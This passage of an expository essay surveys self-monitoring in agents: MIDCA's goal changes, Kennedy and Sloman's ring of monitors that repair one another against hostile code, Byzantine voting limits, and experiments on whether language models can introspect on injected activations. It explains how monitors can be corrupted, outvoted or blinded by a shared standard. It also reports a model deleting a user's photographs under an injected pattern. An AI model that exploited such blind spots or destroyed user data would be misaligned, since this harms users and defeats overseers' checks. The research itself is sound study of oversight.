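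Its developers illustrate the loop with an agent that has to build a sturdy tower of blocks. The tower needs three pieces of mortar, but the agent has only one. The cognitive cycle commits to the goal, but its planner can't produce a plan. The metacognitive cycle compares this part of the trace with an expectation that planning should produce a plan. When it detects the mismatch, it adopts its own goal of giving the cognitive cycle an achievable goal. It then replaces the sturdy tower with an ordinary one, and the cognitive cycle can plan again.

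The developers tested this kind of goal change in 260 runs, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The agent earned one point for each block in a tower and another for each mortared joint, so a tower of four blocks was worth seven points with mortar and four without. They measured each score as a percentage of what the agent would have earned with mortar in every tower. When there was enough mortar, agents that could change their goals did no better than agents that couldn't. When mortar was scarce, agents with fixed goals scored as low as zero, while agents that could change their goals still earned points for plainer towers.

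These results show that lowering goals is useful when resources run out, but they don't show that an agent needs a second cycle to do it, because the experiment compared changing goals with keeping them, not different ways of changing them. The developers describe an alternative in which the planner itself checks for mortar and changes the goal. This is quicker because the planner doesn't have to fail first, but someone has to write the knowledge about changing goals into the planner's methods. The metacognitive cycle can work with any planner and can reason explicitly about the change.

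An earlier MIDCA experiment has a similar limitation. In it, agents built towers from blocks that sometimes caught fire. When fires were frequent, an agent that had learned to put them out scored little better than one that ignored them. An agent that explained the fires as the work of an arsonist, and set itself the goal of catching the arsonist, performed almost perfectly. But it did this in the cognitive cycle, by reasoning about the world.

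### Competition or upkeep

The two designs should fail in different ways. In the Common Model, self-regulation uses cycles that could have gone to the task. Suppose the nursemaid needs 100 cycles to plan how to recharge a baby, and 20 to review whether the plan is going well. If the battery will last for 150 cycles, it can do both. If the battery will last for only 110, it has to skip the review or risk finishing too late. Such an agent will regulate itself worst when it is busiest, and will do most of its learning about itself afterwards. Laird and colleagues accept this, noting that task urgency can prevent metacognition during routine reasoning. Sharing cycles also creates the scarcity that the economic view assumes.

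A separate cycle with its own processing power could do the review while planning continued. But it would need access to the planner and expectations about how the planner should behave, and someone or something would have to keep both up to date. MIDCA's developers wrote its expectations by hand. The system's trace also grows with every phase, so version 1.3 kept only the most recent phase for review. With only that phase, a nursemaid could detect that its planner had just failed, but not that it had failed in the same way four times in an hour.

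A separate metacognitive cycle can still cause delays. In the tower example, the cognitive cycle continues only after the metacognitive cycle has finished. Separation would help only if the two ran at the same time, and the planner might then move on before an instruction reached it.

Researchers could test the difference by giving people or programs a second task that fills working memory, and measuring the proportion of their errors they detect and correct. Counting errors wouldn't be enough, because a second task could cause more errors under either design. The proportion corrected should fall sharply as the load increases if the two kinds of thinking share their machinery, and much less if self-regulation has its own capacity.

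Sloman narrowed the dispute by accepting that meta-management may itself be reactive or deliberative. A rule that stops any search after five minutes is reactive meta-management, while the refrigerator robot's review is deliberative. His third layer is therefore distinguished by dealing with the agent's own processes, and it doesn't require a third style of processing. Beaudoin's account of perturbance also assumes that deliberation and the reflective layer share some capacity.

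The remaining disagreement is about whether self-regulation has its own capacity and its own access to the rest of the mind. Laird and colleagues propose that, in the Common Model, self-regulation has no separate capacity but does have special access, through buffers that carry information about each module. Carruthers denies that people have special access even to their own beliefs and decisions. Evidence for shared capacity would therefore support Laird and colleagues but wouldn't show that Carruthers is right.

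### What the surveys can show

Surveys of existing systems don't settle which design works better. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) examined 84 implemented architectures, each with at least one practical application. It excluded CogAff, which it classes as a philosophical architecture, so it provides no evidence of how well Sloman's scheme performs. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025), citing a later version of the survey, reports that only about a third of cognitive architectures use metacognition.

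Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 systems that store records of their own processing and use them later, for example to diagnose errors or repair themselves. They found promising results for adaptability, for explaining decisions and for overall performance.

But the review also found no shared benchmarks, and many designers had taken their ideas straight from human psychology without building on earlier systems. This makes gains in different systems hard to compare. The 36 systems aren't a representative sample, since the review left out any that monitor themselves without keeping a record.

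A fair comparison would give both designs the same planner, the same tasks and the same total computing time, including the time spent on monitoring. MIDCA's tower-building task would be a reasonable place to start, because MIDCA's developers have already described how to change goals both inside the planner and from a layer above it. The comparison would also need to include failures that nobody anticipated when writing the planner's rules or the monitor's expectations.

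## Monitors that watch one another

In MIDCA, the metacognitive cycle checks the cognitive cycle, but nothing checks the metacognitive cycle. If its expectations about planning were wrong, it could repeatedly replace goals the agent should have kept. A designer could add another cycle to monitor it, but that cycle would need monitoring too. This regress resembles the one about deciding how long to deliberate, except that it concerns reliability rather than effort.

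Suppose one process monitors the nursemaid's planner, another monitors that process, and so on. In a finite system, this chain must eventually reach a monitor that nothing monitors, a monitor that monitors itself, or an earlier monitor in the chain. Theorists have proposed designs of all three kinds: a stack of layers, a top layer that monitors itself, and a ring of monitors with no top.

### Stacks and self-checks

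Minsky's 1987 book *The Society of Mind* describes a stack in which an A-brain deals with the world, a B-brain watches and influences the A-brain, and a C-brain can do the same for the B-brain. Sloman points out that a meta-level's decisions can be as complex as any others, which is a good reason to add such layers. Nolte and colleagues describe SALS, a program with five layers, from a built-in reactive layer up to a "super-reflective" one. Each layer monitors and controls the one below it, which leaves no layer to correct faults in the fifth.

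*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a chain of monitors has to end in a mechanism that doesn't reason. A monitor that detects faults by inference relies on the capacity it is checking, so it needs a further monitor. The paper proposes an alarm that fires when a process crosses some boundary and interrupts it directly, without calculating whether stopping is worth more than continuing. In its example, an autopilot receives contradictory instrument readings in a storm and keeps optimising, while a human pilot feels alarm and takes over.

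The example understates what many autopilots do, which is to compare duplicate sensors and disconnect when the readings disagree. This supports the proposal, since comparing two readings is about as simple as an alarm can be. Engineers can test such a device much more thoroughly than a monitor that reasons. It can still break, though, and if it is the last monitor, nothing in the agent will detect the failure.

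Sloman's alternative, a reflective layer that applies its methods to itself, works for some faults. If the nursemaid's layer spends too long on its reviews, it can apply the same time limit to them as it does to searches. But if the layer's clock is faulty and every process seems to take one second, the layer won't detect that the planner has been searching for an hour. Reviewing its own work won't reveal the fault, because the review will also seem to take one second.

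The self-check fails here because it depends on the same broken part as the work it is checking. This is why Kennedy argues that a single top layer can't monitor its own operation independently. An intruder could alter the code that detects failures or stop it from running. The layer's model of the planner could also be wrong, and the layer would be relying on that same model to detect the error.

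### Kennedy's ring

Kennedy's alternative is to have several monitors watch the main program and one another. She developed it with Sloman to protect software against faults and intrusions, partly inspired by animal immune systems. In the smallest version, two monitors, M1 and M2, watch the main program and each other.

Neither monitor is meta to the other by Nelson and Narens's definition. Kennedy instead treats "meta level" and "object level" as roles, and one component can have both at the same time. M1 has the meta-level role when it inspects M2 and the object-level role when M2 inspects it.

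The monitors have to run continuously and independently. If the main program, M1 and M2 took turns, a fault in the main program could prevent it from handing over control, and neither monitor would start. The design does coordinate repairs, however, because two monitors that change the same component at once could interfere with each other.

With two monitors, the method has four steps:

1. In a protected environment, both monitors observe the main program and learn a model of its normal activity.
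2. Attacks then damage the main program but not the monitors. The monitors take turns at detecting and repairing the damage, and each learns what the other does during a repair.
3. In normal operation, where anything can go wrong, each monitor compares recent records of the main program and of the other monitor with what it has learned.
4. When a record doesn't fit the model, the monitor replaces the faulty component with a trusted backup.

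Without the second step, M1 would have information only about how M2 behaves when there is nothing to repair, so M2's first repair could look like a fault. The step relies on a monitor behaving much the same way when it repairs another monitor as when it repairs the main program. Kennedy makes this more likely by using the same mechanisms for both kinds of repair.

### The Treasure experiments

Kennedy and Sloman built the design in SimAgent and ran it in a simulated world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and has to recharge regularly. The treasure gradually loses value, and the vehicle "dies" if the total falls below a minimum. Two identical copies of the main program each had a monitor, and the monitors could inspect and change each other's processing.

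The trace recorded when the program tested a rule's conditions and when it carried out the rule's actions. According to Nolte and colleagues, each monitor learned how often each event occurred during training. In the 2002 version, an event that had occurred in every training cycle had to occur in every later one. If it didn't, the monitor looked for the rule that should have produced it and restored that rule from a backup.

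Suppose, for example, that the vehicle tests its energy level in all 500 training cycles and turns away from a ditch in 60 of them. A later cycle without an energy test would be an anomaly, but one without a turn would not, because most training cycles had no turn. This method is good at detecting deleted rules, but it might miss a rule that an intruder rewrote rather than deleted, because every expected event could still occur.

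The 2003 version therefore also looked for unfamiliar activity and had separate components that measured how well the vehicle was doing. The researchers deliberately introduced faults, some in the vehicle's perception, so that it might not detect a nearby ditch, and others in the components that detected and repaired faults. Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, report that the system could recover from certain kinds of hostile code that caused wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components were disabled.

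Recovery with damaged monitors is the important result, because a design with a single monitor has nothing to repair that monitor. But the result covers only certain attacks in a simple world, and Kennedy calls the implementation a proof of concept. For only six of the architectures they reviewed, Nolte and colleagues found experiments that compared an agent with and without its memory of its own processing. Kennedy's was not among the six, so it is hard to say how much the ring improves on a single well-made monitor.

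The experiments also exposed a weakness in having only two monitors. While M2 is repairing M1, M1 cannot check the repair, so a bad repair could go unnoticed. A third monitor could watch M2 during the repair. Kennedy later showed that, in a restricted artificial environment, the training also worked with three monitors, each watching the other two.

Even a ring depends on parts that no monitor checks. Kennedy held that nothing should be able to alter the monitoring process, and that even the main program should not be able to influence the traces it leaves. The backups must also be sound, because if an intruder had altered the backup of the ditch detector, M1 could correctly diagnose a fault in the detector and then install the intruder's code. Recording events and storing copies are much simpler than diagnosing faults, so they are easier to protect. But this means the ring ends the regress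 partly as the simple alarm does, by relying on parts too simple to need much monitoring.

### Damage or novelty

A monitor that learns from past activity can detect that something is new, but not whether it is harmful. Suppose the nursemaid discovers that reserving a charger before sending a baby to it saves time. The new routine leaves events in the trace that no monitor has recorded before. If the monitors treat the routine as damage and restore the old planner, the nursemaid will lose the improvement each time it discovers it.

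Kennedy and Sloman's remedy was to react to an anomaly only if performance also got worse, for example if the vehicle's energy fell below the lowest level seen in training. In a hypothetical case, the nursemaid uses its new routine in 200 out of 1,000 cycles, and its performance drops for unrelated reasons in 2 per cent of cycles. Reacting to every novelty would cause 200 needless repairs, but requiring a drop in performance as well would reduce that to about four.

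The disadvantage is that some damage has no measurable effect until it is too late. A corrupted ditch detector doesn't change the nursemaid's results on a day when no baby goes near a ditch. When a baby does, performance may not drop and trigger a repair until the baby has fallen in. This delay adds to any delay in observing the processes themselves.

The monitors could also learn the new routine as normal, but they would have to do so outside the protected environment. If an intruder were active at the time, the monitors could learn its behaviour as normal too.

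### When monitors disagree

Suppose M1 reports that the planner went wrong at step S, while M2 reports that M1 is wrong about S and that the real fault is at step U. Kennedy compares this to a person who suspects a mistake but also suspects that the suspicion is mistaken. A person in this position may become indecisive, while software monitors might keep undoing each other's repairs.

In her simplest solution, the first monitor to reach a decision announces it, and the others wait until its action has had time to take effect. This rule determines which monitor acts, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor is right. If M1 contains hostile code, it may well act first and could then overwrite M2.

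If two monitors report each other as faulty, their reports alone can't show which one is broken, because they would be the same in either case. Other evidence is needed, such as the vehicle's performance or a report from a third monitor. With three monitors, Kennedy used majority voting to decide whether a monitor could carry out a repair.

A majority of three is enough if every monitor receives the same votes. But a faulty monitor might send "repair" to one colleague and "leave" to another. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) analysed this situation in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, and it later became known as the Byzantine generals problem. They required that all the sound members reach the same decision about a report, and that they accept the report if the member who made it is sound. When members can't sign their messages, a group of n can guarantee this despite f faulty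 members only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

For one faulty member, the minimum is four. To see why three are too few, suppose monitor A tells B and C whether to repair the planner, and B and C then tell each other what A said. B hears "repair" from A, but C tells B that A said "leave". There are two possible explanations:

- C is faulty and has misreported A's message. A is sound, so B must accept A's report and choose "repair".
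- A is faulty and really did send "leave" to C. B and C are both sound, so they must make the same choice.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose "repair" in both. But if A is faulty, C has received "leave" from A and "repair" from B. C can't rule out that B is faulty instead, so it has to accept A's report and choose "leave". The two sound monitors therefore make different choices. More rounds of messages don't help, because a faulty monitor can keep sending messages that fit the other explanation.

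A fourth monitor, D, solves the problem. If A is faulty and sends "repair" to B and C but "leave" to D, the three compare messages, and each has two votes for "repair" and one for "leave", so they all choose "repair". If D is faulty instead, A sends "repair" to everyone, and B and C each get two true votes and at most one false vote, from D. The group would need seven monitors to cope with two faulty ones.

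Signed messages remove the need for the fourth monitor. If nobody can forge A's signature, C can't misreport A's message, and A can't send contradictory orders without leaving proof. Inside one machine, the monitors might instead write their votes to a shared memory that all of them read, so none could send different votes to different monitors. With three monitors, two could then outvote a faulty one, provided the memory was reliable.

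The theorem also assumes that a faulty member can send false messages but can't damage sound members. Kennedy's monitors can rewrite each other, so voting protects them only if another mechanism, which could itself fail, prevents a monitor from acting before the vote.

### The price of a shared standard

The main benefit of a ring is that no single monitor's failure disables the rest. Sloman says an intruder would have to disable all the monitors simultaneously to avoid detection. But if each of m monitors watches the main program and the other m − 1 monitors, there are m² connections to maintain. Two monitors need 4 connections, four need 16, and seven, which can tolerate two Byzantine faults, need 49.

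Kennedy accepts that full connection would be inefficient, and suggests that the monitors could vote to drop connections that have been unproductive. But a connection to a component that rarely fails will look unproductive until the component fails. Voting also complicates the monitors, because each has to learn what the others do during a vote as well as during a repair. Kennedy considers this training a significant challenge for large systems. She also points out that mistaken interventions can disrupt the task the monitors are supposed to protect.

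Adding monitors also helps little if they all miss the same faults. Suppose each of two monitors misses one fault in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred, but if they use the same model and methods, they will miss the same one in ten, and the second monitor will help only if the first breaks down. Kennedy argues that M2 needs a different model of the main program from M1's to have any grounds for questioning M1. For example, M1 could follow which rules fire while M2 compares snapshots of the program's memory.

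The advice to make monitors different conflicts with how they learn to repair each other. M1 can recognise a fault in M2 partly because the two reuse the same mechanisms, so M1 can easily predict M2's behaviour. Making them more different reduces the faults that both will miss, but each then has more to learn about the other.

Voting can't correct a standard that all the monitors share. Suppose that during training the nursemaid's planner always served the babies at the far end of the nursery last. Every monitor would learn this as normal. If the planner later began to treat all the babies equally, and the batteries happened to run low that week, the monitors could unanimously flag a fault and restore the old planner.

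## How accurately an agent can observe its own processes

Kennedy's monitors work from traces that the main program records automatically as it runs. People keep no such trace, and a language model may not be consulting one when it answers a question about its own workings. Both can govern themselves only if they describe their own processes accurately, especially when something has gone wrong.

### Accurate reports without access

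Suppose a technician asks the nursemaid why it recharged a certain baby first, and it answers that this baby had the lowest battery. The nursemaid might have read this in a record of the planner's decision, or it might have inferred it from the battery levels, knowing that it usually recharges the lowest battery first. Both methods usually give the same correct answer. But if a fault makes the planner choose the nearest baby, the record will show this, while a nursemaid relying on inference will still give the low battery as the reason. Inference from normal behaviour is least reliable when the agent is behaving abnormally, which is when a reflective layer most needs an accurate report.

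Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report faithful if it matches what the system does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They count a report as introspection only if it is both. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds two conditions. First, the state must influence the report from inside the system, so a model that infers from its own strange output that something is wrong doesn't qualify. Second, the system must represent the fact that it is in the state. If an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, its answer is correct but it hasn't recognised its own state.

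An experimenter can test whether an agent observes the cause of its behaviour or only infers it by making a false cause seem more plausible than the real one and seeing which the agent reports. Psychologists have often used this method. With a language model, an experimenter can also change an internal state directly while keeping the text identical, so the model can't infer the change from the text.

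### Explaining choices that nobody made

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour with general theories about what influences people. As evidence, they noted that these explanations often resembled the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation.

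In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and the researchers found these explanations no less specific, emotional or certain than those for real choices.

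Later studies of this effect, known as choice blindness, found somewhat different detection rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people saw 15 pairs of neutral faces and 15 pairs of sad ones, with three swaps in each set. They detected 34 per cent of the swaps with neutral faces and 18 per cent with sad ones, including those they mentioned only afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 107 of the 264 alterations (41 per cent) that experimenters had made to their ratings. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people may come to like the rejected option more after receiving it.

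People who don't notice that the face they chose was swapped for another may have forgotten it or paid it little attention, so missing the swap doesn't by itself show that they observe their thinking badly. Their explanations are stronger evidence. Someone who says they chose a face for its smile, when they actually rejected that face, can't be reporting what caused their choice. If their explanations of real choices sound the same, some of those may be invented too.

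These experiments concern the causes of choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to or what they plan to do. To abandon a hopeless search, the nursemaid needs to know what it is working on and for how long, and these results give little reason to think people are bad at that. Correcting a bias is harder, because a shopper who always takes the pair on the right but sincerely believes they are judging quality sees no reason to change.

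### Scoring confidence

Researchers can check a confidence judgement against the right answer, which they can't usually do with an explanation. But someone who claims to be 70 per cent sure of every answer, and gets 70 per cent right, is perfectly calibrated even though their confidence can't help them find their mistakes. Confidence also tends to separate right from wrong answers better when the task is easy, so researchers who make a simple comparison can mistake skill at the task for skill at monitoring.

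Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate the two. It first measures performance on the task itself:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If the nursemaid reports a baby in 84 per cent of the glimpses that contain one and in 16 per cent of those that don't, d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2. Now suppose it also rates its confidence after each answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the nursemaid's does. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on language models, describe the usual measure of efficiency:

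M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the information used to answer. If the nursemaid's meta-d′ is 1.4, its ratio is 0.7, so some of the information that guided its answers didn't inform its confidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information the answer didn't, as when someone realises just after pressing a button that it was the wrong one.

In simple tests of perception and memory, people are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their errors, so some human monitoring is reliable enough to act on. Liu and colleagues report that language models' confidence is generally a weak to moderate guide to whether their answers are right. Some commercial models did better than people on some tasks, such as predicting American football results, but these experiments tended to be small. In one set of tests, models were largely overconfident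 and had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had performed, which people were able to do. Another study found that long written reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at assessing those answers.

A good M-ratio doesn't show how an agent produces its confidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that confidence can track accuracy because both depend on the same evidence. A blurred photograph makes people less accurate and less confident, even if they don't inspect their own vision. A nursemaid deciding whether to look at a ditch again can use this confidence without knowing its source. Experimenters have to change an agent's states to find out whether it has access to them.

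### Injecting a concept

A language model represents each piece of its text, called a token, as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. These numbers are among its activations. To find the pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. Concept injection adds this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

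h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's normal activation at one layer, v is the pattern for the concept, and α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model notices that it has been talking about bread, for example, and infers the injected thought from that.

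Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected pattern in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". With nothing injected, the production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. Some failed replies were inconsistent, such as one that denied detecting the pattern for "ocean" but still mentioned the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

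Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other Claude models did worse. Among those others, success had little to do with general ability; training seemed to matter more. Models trained only to predict text often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none did better than chance overall. Variants trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes had many false positives too. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised anything about the concept.

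Another experiment tested whether models use internal information when nobody asks them to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Opus 4.1 normally described the word as an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that reply. The model therefore seems to compare what it has said with some record of what it was about to say, and injecting a false record can defeat this check.

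### What else could produce a "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A forum post, *Introspection or entropy*, argues that this control is too weak. When asked whether the Earth is flat, a model may favour "no" so heavily that a strong push towards "yes" leaves its answer unchanged. The post therefore used the internal scores for "yes" and "no" in 14 open-weight models to measure the push itself. On average, injection shifted answers about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The post proposes that injection shifts answers by making a model less certain of whatever it would otherwise have said.

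In a reply, one of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) objected that the post's experiments kept the injection active while the model answered. In that study, the team injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before asking the question. Their 32-billion-parameter model reported 0.3 per cent of injections by default. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also identified the concepts better, which a greater general tendency to say "yes" can't explain.

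Even a genuine detection may give a model very little information. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. One model, Qwen3-235B, claimed to detect up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named the concept in at most 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people inventing explanations.

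On control questions, in one setting with a concept injected, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16 per cent of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than this in the layers that the main conclusions rest on, but a good part of its tendency to say yes had nothing to do with introspection.

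Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my present state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, the researchers added trials that left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", but they also classified many of the prompted trials as injections. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly favoured "no intervention". Singh and colleagues interpret this as a general sensitivity to irregularity. They conclude that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection, though they don't claim that the models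 lack it.

This objection is strong against the claim that models recognise tampering with their activations, but weaker against the claim that they monitor themselves at all, because a prompt about an obsession also changes their internal state. A person with a fever can tell that they are ill without knowing which infection they have. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might not know where a state came from, but they want evidence that the model represents its state as a state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could do well in the test without such a representation. In Sloman's terms, the rule could still serve as reactive meta-management, but it would lack the categorisation that an agent needs to choose a suitable response.

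### States that never reach the report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters could not usefully detect changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered each model's activations while it worked on ordinary test questions, then asked it whether its computation had changed. The study compared these answers with answers from sham trials, which altered nothing, from trials with random alterations, and from a copy of the model given only the text. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the chance that a real trial gets a higher detection score than a sham one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. One model almost always said that nothing had changed, and another almost always said that something had.

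The models still contained the missing information. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, distinguished real alterations from shams with 96 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 per cent in a second model. After Qwen was trained to report alterations, it answered correctly in all 200 test trials. Without that training it always answered "no change", but its confidence was lower after an alteration (0.62 on average) than after a sham (0.86). Ferrara locates the failure in the path from internal state to verbal report.

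The study doesn't directly replicate Lindsey's, because its alterations didn't represent any concept the model could name. Its random alterations also matched the real ones in how much they disturbed the output in only one model. But Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar result with a meaningful pattern, which other researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with this pattern. In a separate test, the model could delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain pattern, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a pattern for sadness.

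"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. In one writing test, the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but none for physical pain. If the label doesn't fit, a model isn't wrong to omit it. But the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B reported every time that nothing had changed, so the choice of label doesn't fully explain the problem.

Training may teach models to deny internal states they could otherwise report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected thoughts to features in early layers that respond to an injection and suppress later "gate" features, which would otherwise produce the answer "no". In Gemma3-27B, removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 11 to 64 per cent, and false positives from 0 to 7 per cent. But training also seems to have created the ability to detect injections.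 The version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Finding where the change was

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that avoids several of these objections. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The text is the same with or without an injection, and a general push towards "yes" can't identify the right token out of ten. The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue.

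| Model | Right position after injection | Right answer ("none") without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. These averages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials. Results also varied widely. When the labels were digits in random order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection. But accuracy was below chance for random patterns of the same size as the concepts, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

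Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for these reports. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A group of 32 "gate heads", about 3 to 4 per cent of the total, influenced whether a model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. Returning the gate heads to normal suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

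Zou and colleagues therefore reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. In their view, detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change, that dependence doesn't pass through the model's output, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their results show access to something the text couldn't reveal. But the results don't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because a model could locate a disturbance without representing what the disturbed process was doing.

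### Coverage and accuracy

Suppose something disturbs 10 of every 100 processes in an agent, and its monitor matches Opus 4.1's best result, detecting 20 per cent of disturbances with no false alarms. It will report 2 disturbances and miss 8. A process that raises no alarm still has about an 8 per cent chance of being disturbed, hardly better than the 10 per cent before the check. The alarms may also be less reliable than they seem, because 100 trials without a false positive are compatible with an actual false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, the monitor would raise roughly 2.7 false alarms for every 2 real ones. An alarm could prompt a closer look, but the agent couldn't rely on the absence of one to conclude that a process was undisturbed.

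Current models may do better than these figures suggest, since they are stronger than the models tested and Lindsey's two most capable models did best. Better detection would make models' reports more accurate, but it would not necessarily let them report more of their processes. The pain pattern changed what a model did, and an outside probe could read it, but it was absent from the model's own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also suggests that models can report only part of what they represent. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say the reportable part lies within a band of intermediate layers.

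Designers can train models to report more kinds of internal state, but such training, like special rules in an attention filter, mostly covers what somebody thought to include. When Ferrara trained models to report some states and tested them on others, the models often reported nothing or named a similar state from their training.

### A dedicated monitor or general reasoning

A small number of gate heads strongly influence whether a model reports a change, which suggests a dedicated monitor, but the researchers chose these heads for their effect on this one task, and they may do other jobs as well. The detection signal also seems to carry little content, so the model has to fill in the rest from general knowledge, often by guessing "apple". This combination most resembles the proposal by Laird and colleagues, in which special buffers supply limited information about each module and ordinary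 reasoning interprets it. It doesn't refute Carruthers's claim that self-knowledge is always interpretation, because that claim is about people.

Atkinson and colleagues show that self-reports can also become accurate without an apparent separate observer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, such as how much a character cared about a washing machine's noise and price. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

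In the accurate version, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made it accessible to the mechanisms the model already had for putting things into words. They then compared 32 pairs of models that made similarly good choices but differed in how accurately they described them. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same components matter for choosing and reporting, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In these models, a report is accurate when it draws on the same stored information as the decision.

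Findings about one kind of self-report may not hold for others. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds only a moderate overlap between the attention heads involved in reporting injected signals and those involved in reporting naturally arising ones. It leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access to their own states.

Extra training made the model much better at describing its choices, which is also surprising given Sloman's account of skill. If practice moves a skill into fast processes that the reflective layer can hardly inspect, the model should have become worse at describing its choices as it learned to make them. Smaller models in the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose just as well, but their descriptions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

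## How far an agent can steer the processes it observes

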